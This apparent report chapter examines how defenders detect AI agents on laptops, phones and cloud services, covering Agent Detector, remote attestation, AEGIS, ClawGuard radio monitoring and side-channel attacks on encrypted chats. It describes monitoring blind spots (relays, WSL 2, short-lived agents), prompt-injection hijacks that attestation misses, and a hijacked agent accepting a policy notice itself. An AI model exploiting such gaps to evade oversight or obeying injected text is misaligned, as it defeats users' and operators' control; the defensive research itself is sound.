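Canale and Soulis make this precise with pairs of programs they call behavioural twins. For example, one script contacts a language model every few seconds and passes commands to a shell. Its twin is the same script with the model's address replaced by that of a public package index. The twin is ordinary automation, but it starts the same processes and makes connections at the same times.

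The two programs behave identically, so a detector that uses only behaviour must flag both or neither. Chen and colleagues made the same argument about attacks that look identical to updates. To tell the programs apart, a defender has to know which service each one connects to.

The argument applies to exact twins. Real agents may differ from ordinary automation in ways that a better behavioural detector could use. For example, language models usually send their replies in small pieces, and an agent often runs a command just after a reply ends. Canale and Soulis accept this and leave such detectors for later work.

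### Twelve agents on one workstation

The program Agent Detector uses two methods to identify the AI service a process is connected to. Windows briefly stores the site names it has looked up, with their addresses, in the DNS cache, so Agent Detector can match a connection's address to a recent name. It can also check the address against ranges that some model providers publish and use only for their models. It compares the results with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. If a process is connected to one of these services and has started a shell, Agent Detector reports a probable agent.

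Canale and Soulis tested this on one Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents, three AI components that weren't agents by themselves, and nine harmless workloads, including three behavioural twins and five ordinary developer tasks. The synthetic agents contacted real services with invalid keys, so they received no answers from a model, and most ran harmless commands. The researchers repeated everything five times with an ordinary user's permissions.

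Agent Detector found all 12 agents in most runs, found all three components every time, and flagged none of the harmless workloads. A simpler rule flags any process with an encrypted web connection and a shell below it in the process tree. It found ten of the agents, but also flagged all three twins and a routine package installation. A search for known program names found none of the synthetic agents.

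The result supports the argument about twins, but the perfect score overstates Agent Detector's accuracy. Canale and Soulis had corrected the detector after seeing it fail on some of the same tests. One earlier version flagged a harmless workload, and the next missed every agent whose provider used a shared delivery network. The tests also included only nine harmless workloads, so even with no false alarms, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 28%.

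In a separate check on the first author's workstation, Agent Detector correctly reported the status of all nine AI tools checked, including three that had left only old folders behind and one that wasn't installed. This gives some reassurance about its accuracy on known products.

### Agents that a scan misses

The main test scanned each agent within seconds of its start. In ordinary use, Agent Detector scans once an hour, and the evidence may not last that long.

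Many AI services use a content-delivery network, whose servers also carry traffic for unrelated websites, so the address alone doesn't identify the service. The name that would identify it stays in the DNS cache for only one to five minutes. In a test of four such services, every agent stayed connected for six minutes, but Agent Detector couldn't identify any of the connections after 295 seconds. If an agent opens one connection and keeps it for an hour, an hourly scan has at best a 1 in 12 chance of running while the name is still cached, unless another program looks up the name again. For OpenAI, whose cache entries last at most a minute, the chance is about 1 in 60.

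Agents that connect only when they need the model are also easy to miss. Canale and Soulis ran one that called Anthropic every ten seconds and closed its connection five seconds after each call. Agent Detector found it in 15 of 40 scans (38%) run at random times. The connection alone was enough to detect the agent because Anthropic has a dedicated address range. For a provider on a shared network, a scan would also have to catch one of the agent's brief shells, which happened in only four scans.

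Agent Detector missed three other agents completely:

- One ran for five seconds and finished before the scan.
- Another reached its model through a relay, an intermediate server that passes requests on, whose address wasn't in the catalogue.
- The last ran in WSL 2, a Windows feature that runs Linux in a virtual machine. Its processes and connections don't appear in the lists that Windows keeps for the rest of the computer.

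Continuous EDR logging could record the five-second agent and would retain names after the DNS cache had dropped them. It wouldn't necessarily show what was at the other end of the relay or what was happening inside WSL 2.

An inventory may also go out of date quickly because agents can create scripts, scheduled tasks and even other agents. Canale and Soulis model the growing stock of unapproved software like this:

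next month's stock = (1 − δ + σφ) × this month's stock + ρ × people using unapproved agents

Here δ is the share of the stock that disappears each month, φ is the share that can create new items by itself, σ is the number each of those creates per month, and ρ is the number created per user. The stock grows exponentially if σφ is greater than δ. For example, if every 100 items produce ten more each month and the company removes five, the total keeps rising even if nobody new starts using agents. Nobody has measured σ, so the model doesn't show that any real company has reached this point.

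### Machines that belong to someone else

Canale and Soulis studied only managed Windows laptops. They excluded unmanaged personal devices, Macs, Linux computers and agents that run entirely in the cloud, so their results don't provide even a rough coverage figure for the machines where defenders have the least authority.

The owner of a home computer could run a scanner on it, but the owner's employer would usually find an agent only when the agent used the company's accounts or networks. A contractor's employer may monitor the contractor's laptop well without giving any of the records to the client whose code is on it. The client could require contractors to use laptops it supplies, but that is expensive for a two-week job.

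Agents that use local models are harder to find because there is no provider account to list and no model traffic on the network. Agent Detector did find one such agent, because its model used Ollama's usual port. A model on a different port could go undetected unless it loaded a component that Agent Detector recognised. Sysdig cites a count of 175,000 Ollama servers, but it includes only those open to the internet, so it doesn't measure how many people run local models privately.

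### Muse and Dots

**Phones** often only send instructions to an agent that runs elsewhere. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that each Muse has its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with a browser and storage for the user's credentials. People can control it through an app or WhatsApp. A sensor on the phone might find the app, but the agent's processes and most of its connections are on Meta's computers.

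A few weeks after the September launch of Meta's Muse agent, more than 3 million people were giving it a prompt each week, according to internal figures reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. By late October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Сизов's *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put daily use at about 25% of the people who had created a Muse. That would be at least 2.5 million people a day.

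There doesn't seem to be a public user count for OpenAI's Dots. OpenAI first offered them to subscribers to its Pro plan, then extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, 2 December). They are also on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, so a company may have agents without any employee installing one.

*OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots keep working after the user closes the app, which suggests they run at least partly in the cloud, as OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent did. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as completing tasks on the user's computer, so they may leave some traces there too.

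Meta and OpenAI can list the agents they host far more completely than anyone can list the agents on home computers. But a bank or employer can't get that list and has to recognise each agent when it arrives. Keverenge reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses, which should make their messages easy to recognise. However, Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Dots can also sign in to websites with passwords from the user's password manager. A website may then record only that the user signed in.

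A defender can sometimes list an agent without being able to inspect it. Meta plans a version of Muse whose virtual machine is encrypted with a key that only the user holds, so even Meta can't read the contents. Meta would presumably still know that the agent exists, but would have much less evidence of a hijack.

### Coverage by device and vantage point

No study has tested every vantage point on the same set of agents. The evidence so far suggests roughly this:

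| Device and agent | Employer's device sensor | Network monitor | Receiving service | Model or agent provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed laptop, known product | Usually finds it | Finds a connection to an AI service, but not the program | Finds some browsing agents and those that sign requests | Can list the account |
| Managed laptop, home-made script | May find it while it runs | Same, unless it uses an unknown relay | Rarely tells it from other scripts | Can list the account, unless a relay hides it |
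| Managed laptop, agent in WSL 2 | Misses it without a sensor inside WSL 2 | Finds a connection to an AI service | Finds some | Can list the account |
| Managed laptop, local model | Finds common setups | Finds no model traffic | Finds some | Has no record |
| Home computer or contractor's laptop, remote model | Has no access unless the owner agrees | Works only on the network the device is using | Finds some | Can list the account, but may not know the employer |
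| Home computer or contractor's laptop, local model | Has no access unless the owner agrees | Finds no model traffic | Finds some | Has no record |
| Phone controlling a cloud agent | May find the app | May find the app's connection | Finds some | Can list every agent it hosts |

Model providers have the broadest coverage, since a single provider can list accounts used on both managed and unmanaged devices. But the number of accounts may not match the number of agents, because someone may run the same agent on three computers with one account, or use one key for both an agent and an ordinary chatbot. The provider could look for requests that include a list of tools, but some ordinary applications send such lists too.

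### Getting a real coverage figure

A coverage figure is a simple fraction:

coverage = agents on the defender's list ÷ all agents in use

Measuring the share of agents that can be found is hard because it requires knowing how many there are in total. Canale and Soulis propose running Agent Detector silently on a pilot group for a few weeks, after informing and consulting staff, and reporting only totals. This would show which agents it finds in ordinary use and how often it raises false alarms, but the totals would leave out any agents it missed.

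A second, independent search could help estimate how many were missed. Ecologists do something similar when they mark the animals they catch and then check how many turn up in a second catch:

estimated total = found by first search × found by second search ÷ found by both

Suppose the hourly scan finds 60 agents, a search of the company's network logs finds 50, and 30 appear in both. The estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100, so the scan's estimated coverage is 60%. But this method overestimates coverage when both searches have the same blind spot. If another 50 agents use local models and neither search can find them, the real total is 150 and the scan's coverage is only 40%.

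Researchers could check a scan for blind spots by planting harmless agents of every class on volunteers' machines, some in WSL 2 and some with local models. They would then need to thoroughly inspect a random sample of laptops to learn how common each class is. If known products made up 70% of agents and the scan found 95% of them, while home-made scripts made up the other 30% and it found 20% of those, the scan would find about 73% of all agents. The inspectors should promise not to punish anyone for using an unapproved agent, or people will remove the evidence before the inspection.

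For personal devices, the best approach is probably a paid panel of randomly chosen households, like those that measure television audiences. Members would let researchers record every agent on their computers and phones, including cloud agents controlled from those devices. With members' permission, researchers could then ask model providers, websites and internet providers which of those agents each had identified.

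If a defender could find about a third of agents, a panel of roughly 340 randomly chosen agents would be enough to estimate that share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Separate figures for phones, home computers and contractors' laptops would require a larger panel. The researchers should also record what each agent can access, because missing an agent that can make bank payments matters more than missing one that only checks the weather.

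## Can evidence from someone else's machine be trusted?

A household that volunteers for a research panel has little reason to tamper with the recordings, but a bank or a booking site can't assume the same about a stranger. Anyone who controls a laptop, whether its owner or an attacker, can alter its telemetry or copy its signing keys. A contractor who has broken a client's rules on agents could delete a few lines from the log before handing it over.

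Remote attestation is the main technical answer to this problem. A machine sends signed evidence about the software it is running, and the signature comes from hardware that ordinary programs can't alter.

### How remote attestation works

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an IETF document, set out the usual model:

- The **attester** is the machine that has to show what it is running.
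- The **evidence** is the set of facts it sends, usually with a signature.
- The **verifier** checks the evidence against known good values.
- The **relying party** uses the verifier's result to decide what to allow.

Suppose Alice's bank wants to check her laptop before it accepts a payment from her agent. The bank is the relying party, and it can run the verifier itself or use another company's. If the laptop has a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and measurements, the check goes roughly like this:

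1. **Starting from a root of trust.** The first code to run sits in memory that is very hard to change. The bank has no evidence about this code, so it relies on the manufacturer's word.
2. **Measuring.** The first code calculates a hash of the next program, the bootloader, before starting it. A hash is a short value that changes if the program does. The bootloader then measures the kernel in the same way.
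3. **Recording.** The TPM combines each measurement with the value already in a register: new value = hash(old value, measurement). Software can add to this register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so a malicious kernel can't erase the measurement made before it started.
4. **Challenging.** The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
5. **Signing.** The TPM signs the register values and the nonce with a key that stays inside the chip.
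6. **Checking.** The verifier confirms the signature and the nonce, compares the measurements with the values for approved software, and sends its result to the bank.

The nonce stops an attacker from recording a valid answer and resending it later. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested this on a software imitation of a TPM. The verifier accepted a fresh answer, rejected an old one and detected a change in the measurement that stood for the agent's model. Sokolov also included a hash of the agent's action record in the signed answer, and the check failed when a forged record replaced the real one. The experiment shows that the steps work together, but not how well a real TPM resists tampering by its owner.

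### What different hardware can prove

Three kinds of hardware or service could supply evidence about an agent:

| | TPM | Phone integrity service | Trusted execution environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can show | Which measured software the machine loaded | A request came from a genuine app on an approved phone | A particular program ran in a protected area and produced a particular output |
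| What it leaves out | Programs that nothing measured, and most changes after loading | Why the app made the request | Whether the program is safe, and what happens outside the protected area |
| Consumer devices | Most recent Windows PCs. Macs use Apple's Secure Enclave chip instead. | Android phones with Google Play. iPhones have a similar service. | Phones, mainly for fingerprints and keys. Environments for general programs are mostly on cloud servers. |

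Google's Play Integrity service for phones verifies that a request comes from an unmodified app that Google Play installed on a certified Android device, according to *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* (Elliott and Lynch, 2025). The result has several levels, and dotmagazine (2026) advises app developers to give full access only at the strongest, which requires hardware-backed evidence and a locked bootloader.

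Developers can also check a phone's hardware without Play Integrity. Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* explains how a server can follow a chain of certificates from a key on the phone to Google's root key. The *Attestation compatibility guide* from GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, suggests trying this check first so that devices that fail Play Integrity aren't shut out.

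Neither check helps with a coding agent on a laptop. For Meta's Muse, the checks could show that Alice has the genuine app on her phone, but the agent itself runs in Meta's cloud.

A cloud agent is better suited to a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program even from the machine's operating system. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw and an open-source guardrail in such an environment on Amazon's cloud. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's replies or actions. For each reply, the environment signed two hashes, one of the guardrail program and one of the user's message and the agent's response. Users could then confirm, without seeing the developer's private agent, that the guardrail had run.

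In the researchers' tests, the check caught all 10 altered guardrails, all 100 altered attestations and all 100 altered responses. The protected environment made the guardrails and responses 25% to 38% slower, and the server cost about 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one.

But one of the guardrails missed nearly half of the unsafe content in its test. The attestation proved only that this guardrail had run, and Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise attestation as proof of safety.

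The verifier also has to know what the hash stands for. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests that if an agent's code is secret, an auditor could inspect it and publish the findings with the code's hash. The bank would then have to trust the auditor as well as the hardware.

### A hijacked agent with correct measurements

Like signed requests, attestation doesn't detect a hijack, because a hijack changes the text an agent reads rather than its program. If a hotel review tricks Alice's agent into paying an attacker, the measurements are still correct, the signature is genuine and the nonce is fresh, so the bank's verifier approves the laptop.

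In simplified form:

- evidence = hash(code and settings)
- action = f(code and settings, text the agent reads)

Changing the text affects the action but not the evidence.

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, measured this in a simulation of organisations whose agents call one another. Before an agent acted, their system compared its model, a tool and its system prompt (its standing instructions) with approved versions. They ran each attack on five language models, with these results:

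| Attack | Stopped without attestation | Stopped with attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replace a tool | 81% | 100% |
| Replace the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Hide instructions in data the agent reads | 52% | 52% |

The three perfect scores follow almost directly from the design, because the system compares exactly the items that the attacker replaced. It does not check the data an agent reads, and Nguyen and Husain treat hidden instructions as a separate problem. The 52% came from models that resisted the instructions on their own. Two models never resisted, while another did so 93% of the time.

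Adding the text to the evidence wouldn't be enough. Jin and colleagues already include a hash of the user's message, which proves what the message was. But a verifier needs something to compare a text with to decide whether it is acceptable, and there is no list of approved hotel reviews.

Attestation still helps against an attacker who replaces the agent or removes a sensor. If the measurements cover the kernel and the EDR software, an employer has better reason to believe the EDR's telemetry, but the telemetry must still contain evidence of the hijack.

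### Attesting behaviour

Some researchers therefore want machines to send signed evidence of what an agent does. Li, Niu and colleagues call this behavioural attestation in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026). Their system, AEGIS, is for scientific computing clusters, where many researchers share machines and storage.

AEGIS begins with limits for each task. An agent that analyses genetic data might be allowed to read one project's folder, run certain tools, contact its model provider and send out a set amount of data. The user can write these limits, start from a template or have a language model infer them from the task description. AEGIS signs the limits and ties them to the job's number, so an attacker can't substitute looser ones.

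On each machine, eBPF probes record the agent's system calls, much as AgentSight's do, and count the data it reads and writes. Once a second, the machine signs these records and sends them to a central verifier. If the agent has broken a limit, AEGIS can slow the job, cut it off from shared storage, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

Li and colleagues tested four kinds of attack:

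- **Shared files:** an attacker hides instructions in scientific data.
- **Shared machines:** another user's job leaves instructions in a temporary folder.
- **Tools:** a compromised tool returns instructions to the agent.
- **Teams:** one hijacked agent copies data to a shared folder, and another sends it out.

AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, with a median delay of about half a second. Most of that delay came from the reporting schedule, because the attacks began halfway through a one-second interval. With a ten-second interval, detection took five seconds.

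The attacks sent out between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected them. That is a tiny part of a scientific dataset but enough to contain a password or a cloud key. AEGIS might therefore protect most of a research archive but detect a package installed through Agentjacking too late to stop it from stealing a developer's credentials.

AEGIS raised no alarms over 42 harmless actions, but with a sample that small, its false-positive rate could be as high as 7%. The attacks in the test also all broke a limit or matched a known pattern. In a separate simulation, removing any one of four specialised checks let one attack through, and checking only file paths caught none of the attacks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS can't treat an action as a violation if the limits allow it. The limits are therefore as hard to write as narrow permissions.

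The setting also gives AEGIS advantages that a website lacks. The cluster's operators install the probes, launch every job and run the verifier. The AEGIS design assumes that the kernel, the job scheduler and the software that collects the records are trustworthy. On a home laptop, the owner controls all of the software that would produce the evidence.

### Control of the kernel

Whoever controls the kernel can defeat software sensors on the same machine. EDR, AgentSight and AEGIS all depend on the kernel for information about which files a program opened and which servers it contacted, so an attacker who controls it can hide events or supply false ones. The resulting records may still carry a valid signature, because the signing software cannot independently check them.

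A hijacked agent starts with less control than this, since it normally has only its user's permissions. But a malicious package may exploit a flaw to gain more, and the owner of a personal computer can often install a modified kernel. Attestation can reveal a modified kernel when the machine starts, but it measures the kernel as it loads, so it may miss a later takeover of an approved kernel.

*ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that is meant to work without trusting any of the computer's software. It uses radio receivers to record the faint electromagnetic emissions from the computer's processor and memory. Searching a database and compressing a log file use the processor, memory and disk differently, so their emissions differ. An attacker who controls the kernel can't edit the recordings, but could change what the computer does to make them harder to interpret.

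The researchers placed two radios about 2 centimetres from a laptop running OpenClaw. Their main collection has 12,232 recordings, covering 16 harmless skills and 22 attacks. ClawGuard divides each recording into short overlapping windows, calculates 320 features for each window and uses a random forest to look for signs of an attack. It then combines the results to judge the whole recording.

In the main test, ClawGuard flagged all 1,650 attack recordings and 1.16% of the 10,150 normal ones. If attackers hijacked one session in 10,000 and each recording represented one session, about one alarm in 117 would be real. That is a higher share than for any detector compared earlier at this attack rate, though the tests were very different.

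However, one of the radio frequencies had partly picked up changes in processor speed made by the laptop's power management. When the researchers chose steadier frequencies and collected new recordings, ClawGuard caught 90.3% of attacks and wrongly flagged 30% of the background recordings. These results are probably a better guide to practical use than the earlier ones, because an attacker who controls the operating system can change the power settings.

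ClawGuard also reveals much less about an agent's purpose than a log would. It distinguished three selected skills fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.89, but the score fell to 0.15 with 16 skills. Emailing a file to an attacker probably produces much the same emissions as emailing it to a colleague. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that detecting an attack with the same emissions as permitted work remains an open problem.

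The equipment costs about $1,500 and needs calibration for each computer. The researchers say that its performance on other devices or different days is still limited. A company might reasonably install it beside a few important servers, but a website would need two radios next to every visitor's laptop, which requires more cooperation from the owner than installing a program.

### Proposals and adoption

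Proposals to attest agents on personal devices are at an early stage. *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) proposes using a TPM or Apple's Secure Enclave to show that an agent is running an authorised model and policy. The paper lists prompt injection among the problems the protocol doesn't detect. It calls a valid attestation from an agent whose behaviour has drifted "a false signal of behavioral identity continuity".

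That version expired on 7 October. The IETF's *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, a 2025 proposal for attesting what an agent can do, is also no longer active. IETF drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews them, so expiry doesn't mean that the IETF rejected either idea, but it isn't a sign of rapid adoption.

Other proposals depend on large companies. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026), written at Huawei, defines standard statements about an agent's model, training data and access rules, with options for mobile networks. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (2026) proposes a new phone operating system in which every agent has a registered identity and the phone keeps an audit record. Phone makers would have to adopt the system before a bank could rely on it.

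Nguyen and Husain have released software that anyone can install, but its reports come from the computer the agent runs on. They acknowledge that the software can't detect false reports if that computer is compromised. Attestation doesn't seem to be widely used for agents on consumer devices.

Experience with phone apps suggests that adoption could be slow even when the technology is ready. In *AttestLens*, MacDonald and Herwig (2026) searched the code of 125,421 Android apps that they downloaded in April 2025. About 90% referred to neither Play Integrity nor its predecessor, SafetyNet.

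Of the 12,847 apps with "bank" in their package names, only 321 (2.5%) referred to Play Integrity. Another 1,005 referred only to SafetyNet, which Google had shut down in January. The checks may cover a larger share of users than of apps, because apps with at least a million downloads were more likely to use Play Integrity. Still, a bank that doesn't check its own app is unlikely to be the first to demand evidence about a customer's agent.

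### A test with uncooperative owners

Attestation needs some cooperation from the owner, because something on the device has to answer the verifier's challenge. A website can give owners a reason to cooperate by refusing service to those who don't answer. It is unclear whether owners who want access could cheat, and whether the evidence would reveal a hijack that the owner doesn't know about.

Researchers could test cheating by giving ordinary laptops and phones to security experts, who would have full control of the software and could open the cases. The experts would try to pass a bank's check while running a modified agent, either by forging the evidence or by having an unmodified machine answer the challenge for them. Birkholz and colleagues already require designers to prevent a verifier from accepting evidence about the wrong machine. They also note that an organisation may trust a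 device on its own premises but not one somebody else owns, partly because physical possession makes more attacks possible.

The percentage of experts who succeed would matter less than whether other people could copy their methods. A bank might tolerate an attack that takes a laboratory and a week of work per laptop. But if 99 experts failed and one found a method that anyone could download for free, the bank could no longer rely on the check.

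A separate test, using honest owners and unmodified agents, could stage hijackings like those in the proposed trial of detectors but give the verifier only the evidence that each device sent. If the measurements were correct in both hijacked and normal sessions, that would confirm that correct measurements don't reveal a hijacking. The test could then add behavioural records, whose true-positive and false-positive rates would show how reliably they detect hijackings.

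Researchers also need to count the honest people who would fail the check. Some have old laptops without a suitable chip, some use an operating system the verifier doesn't recognise, and others would refuse to send the evidence. If one customer in ten fell into these groups, a bank might still require attestation for large transfers but probably not for everyday payments.

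## What monitoring reveals about the people who use the machines

A bank that required attestation for everyday payments would turn away honest customers along with dishonest ones. Advocates of an open web consider this a serious harm in itself, because they think anyone should be able to use the web on any computer, with any software that follows its public standards, without a company's approval.

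Privacy advocates object to the monitoring too. An agent reads its user's email, opens their files and signs in to their accounts, so a record of its actions is also a record of the user's private life. The record may also include private information about other people. For example, a friend might write to Alice about his divorce without ever having agreed to let her employer's security team read the message.

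Both groups can accept that hijacked agents do damage. If attackers hijack one session in 10,000, a system that records every session collects 9,999 normal sessions for each hijacked one. Nearly all of the privacy loss falls on people whose agents are working properly. Thieves, courts or a future manager may also find other uses for the records.

### What each defender can learn

| Vantage point | What the defender collects | What it may reveal about the user |
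|---|---|---|
| Device | Commands, file names and sometimes prompts | Health, money, family and working hours |
| Network | Addresses, packet sizes and timing | Which services they use, and sometimes what they ask about |
| Receiving service | Typing, scrolling, mouse movements and browser details | A fingerprint that can link their visits |
| Model provider | Conversations and the results of tool calls | Almost anything they asked or the agent read |

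On the device, a file name alone can be revealing. If Alice's agent opens `clinic-results.pdf`, an EDR record of the name suggests that she has had a medical test. Hooks or AgentSight could also copy the prompt in which she asked what the results meant.

A website that wants to find the agents among its visitors has to run its scripts on everyone. FP-Agent uses typing rhythm to separate people from agents, but this rhythm also differs between people, and some banks use it to check customers' identities.

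The model provider needs the conversation to produce a reply, so it has the most sensitive records whether or not it looks for hijackings. Monitoring gives it a reason to keep them longer and let more people read them. Even if the provider promises to delete them, a court may prevent it from doing so. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case.

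### Guessing the topic of an encrypted chat

Network monitoring can reveal some of the content of encrypted messages through packet sizes and timing. It looks like the least intrusive choice because the monitor can't read the messages directly. *ANT* (2026), a dataset of agents' network traffic, presents traffic analysis as a way for organisations to govern agents without inspecting what users write.

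Chatbots usually send each token of a reply as the model produces it. Encryption hides a token's letters but not its length. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used this to read replies from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. They worked out the length of each token from the packet sizes, then trained language models to turn the list of lengths into likely sentences. The models used each guessed sentence to help guess the next, and they learned the assistant's stock phrases from sample replies.

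The attack accurately reconstructed 27% of the assistant's replies and identified the topic of 53%. In one example, the assistant asked a user for more details about a rash, and the reconstruction got all but two words right. The attack didn't recover the user's messages, but a reply about a rash reveals much of what the user asked.

Cloudflare responded by adding text of random length to each streamed token. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) then tested an attack that guesses only the conversation's topic. It uses the whole sequence of packet sizes and delays, so it can work even when a provider sends several tokens at once.

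McDonald and Bar Or, at Microsoft, wrote 100 versions of a question on one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering chats by their encrypted replies. The main score averages precision over different levels of recall, where 100% is perfect. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the models. The lowest score was 71.2%, for a small Amazon model.

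Nearly half of those chats were about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or also estimated the results if only one in 10,000 were. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the target chats without any false alarms. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the research, warns that an oppressive government could use this method to look for people asking about protests, banned material or elections.

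The projection is weaker than it sounds. The published figures imply that each test included only about 2,300 unrelated chats. With no false alarms among those, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.13%. At that rate:

- Target chats found per 10,000 unrelated ones = 1 × 20% = 0.2
- False alarms = 10,000 × 0.13% ≈ 13
- Share of alarms that are right = 0.2 ÷ 13.2 ≈ 1 in 65

Rare events are hard to detect for an eavesdropper, as they are for a defender looking for hijacked agents. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that their projection goes well beyond their data. They also found that more training data improved the attack. A government could watch the same person for months, and it might not care much about false alarms.

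They tested three fixes on GPT-4o mini, a model that the fixes helped less than most:

| Fix | What the provider does | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | Adds fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

By November 2025 OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had deployed protections. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding, and Microsoft considers the attack no longer practical against its service. Microsoft's view is believable despite the 92.9% score, because a classifier that does well when half the chats are on the target topic can still be useless when only one in 10,000 is.

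Speculative decoding, a technique in which a model speeds up its replies by guessing several tokens ahead, also leaks information, because the number of correct guesses affects the traffic. In research included in Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, an eavesdropper could use this to tell which of 50 known prompts someone had sent, with over 75% accuracy under favourable settings. An eavesdropper may also learn about the person. In the AgentPrint study of 49 volunteers, the correct broad occupation was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time.

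Defenders who monitor networks rely on the same message sizes and timing that leak information about people's conversations. If providers padded every message and evened out the timing, those conversations would be safer, but a company would find it harder to recognise an agent by its traffic.

### Silent discovery or a notice

An employer that monitors devices can choose whether employees know about it. Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Cloud Apps GenAI app discovery* describes the discovery of AI apps as "transparent to end users" unless the company blocks an app. In IT jargon, "transparent" means that users don't notice it. Canale and Soulis quote another Microsoft guide, on finding local agents, which states that "end users are not notified or affected".

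According to Microsoft, Defender's inventory records when it first found each agent and when it last updated the entry. Microsoft also offers administrators a preview feature that continuously checks managed Windows computers for OpenClaw and lists the devices that have it.

Microsoft says that when Defender's runtime protection blocks an agent's action, the user gets an explanation in the agent's terminal and a Windows notification. An employee whose agent never triggers a block gets neither. An employer can tell its staff about the monitoring, but has to do so separately.

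Canale and Soulis designed Agent Detector to tell users directly when it finds an unapproved agent. It opens a window that lists the tools it found and links to the company's AI policy. The window has no close button, and the user must tick a box before dismissing it. The window returns after every hourly scan until the agent is gone. The current version doesn't interrupt people who have only approved tools, although an earlier one did.

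Canale and Soulis argue that most people use unapproved agents in good faith and would comply if they knew the rules. Blocking the agents might push people to use personal devices, where the company finds nothing. This seems right for ordinary employees, but a notice about the rules does little about a hijacked agent. The company also can't be sure that a person read the notice. Any program running under the user's account can create the record of acceptance, so a hijacked agent could in principle accept the notice itself.

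The two approaches are closer in practice than they sound. Canale and Soulis would run their silent trial of Agent Detector before turning on the individual notices, but they would tell the workforce about the trial in advance.

### The rules in France

France's labour code requires employers to tell employees about a system before using it to collect personal information about them. A company with at least 50 employees must also inform and consult its works council before it introduces a way to monitor their activity. Any restriction on employees' rights must be justified by the work and proportionate to its purpose.

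The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds further conditions, which Canale and Soulis apply to agent detection:

- **A legal basis.** A private employer would normally rely on its legitimate interest in securing its systems, which the GDPR recognises. Consent rarely works because employees can't freely refuse, so ticking the box in Agent Detector's notice doesn't count as consent.
- **Data minimisation.** The employer may collect only what it needs for its purpose. An inventory of agents doesn't require copies of prompts.
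- **Information.** Employees must learn about the collection when it happens. A pop-up can contribute to this but doesn't replace a general explanation to the workforce.
- **An impact assessment.** The employer must assess necessity and proportionality if the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. Canale and Soulis advise assuming that an hourly scan of every laptop needs one.

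France's data protection authority, the CNIL, generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check for a less intrusive method. In December 2024 it fined a property company €40,000 for practices that included using software to log employees' inactivity and take regular screenshots of their computers.

Agent transcripts can mix work with private messages. France's highest civil court ruled in 2001, in a case involving Nikon, that an employer couldn't read an employee's personal messages on a work computer, even if it had banned personal use. A company that records every prompt would probably collect some such messages. Collecting only the names of agents avoids most of this privacy problem.

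Other places require less. New York State, for example, requires private employers to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring, but not to consult a works council. These rules mainly limit what a defender collects, and do much less to protect someone a website blocks because their computer failed a check.

### Web Environment Integrity

Google engineers proposed a check of this kind for the whole web in 2023, called Web Environment Integrity. A website could request evidence about a visitor's device through the browser. An attester, such as Google Play on an Android phone, would examine the device and sign a verdict on whether it and its software were genuine. The website would then decide how far to trust the visitor. The engineers hoped to reduce fake advertising clicks, automated accounts and cheating in online games.

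Websites might refuse everyone without a good verdict, so the proposal discussed a safeguard called a holdback. The browser would withhold the verdict on a small share of visits, even from approved devices, so a website that refused every visitor without one would lose real customers. But an attacker could then pretend to be a customer whose verdict had been withheld. A larger holdback would give unusual devices more protection but make the check less useful, and the proposal didn't settle whether to have one at all.

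The plan drew strong opposition that July. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, objected that no single party should decide which devices, operating systems and browsers may access the web. The makers of the browsers Brave and Vivaldi also opposed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that a computer's owner should control what the computer discloses about itself. Critics worried particularly about Google because it owns the most popular browser, a huge advertising business and the proposed attester for Android.

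Google dropped the proposal in November 2023, citing the feedback. It turned to a narrower version for media embedded in Android apps.

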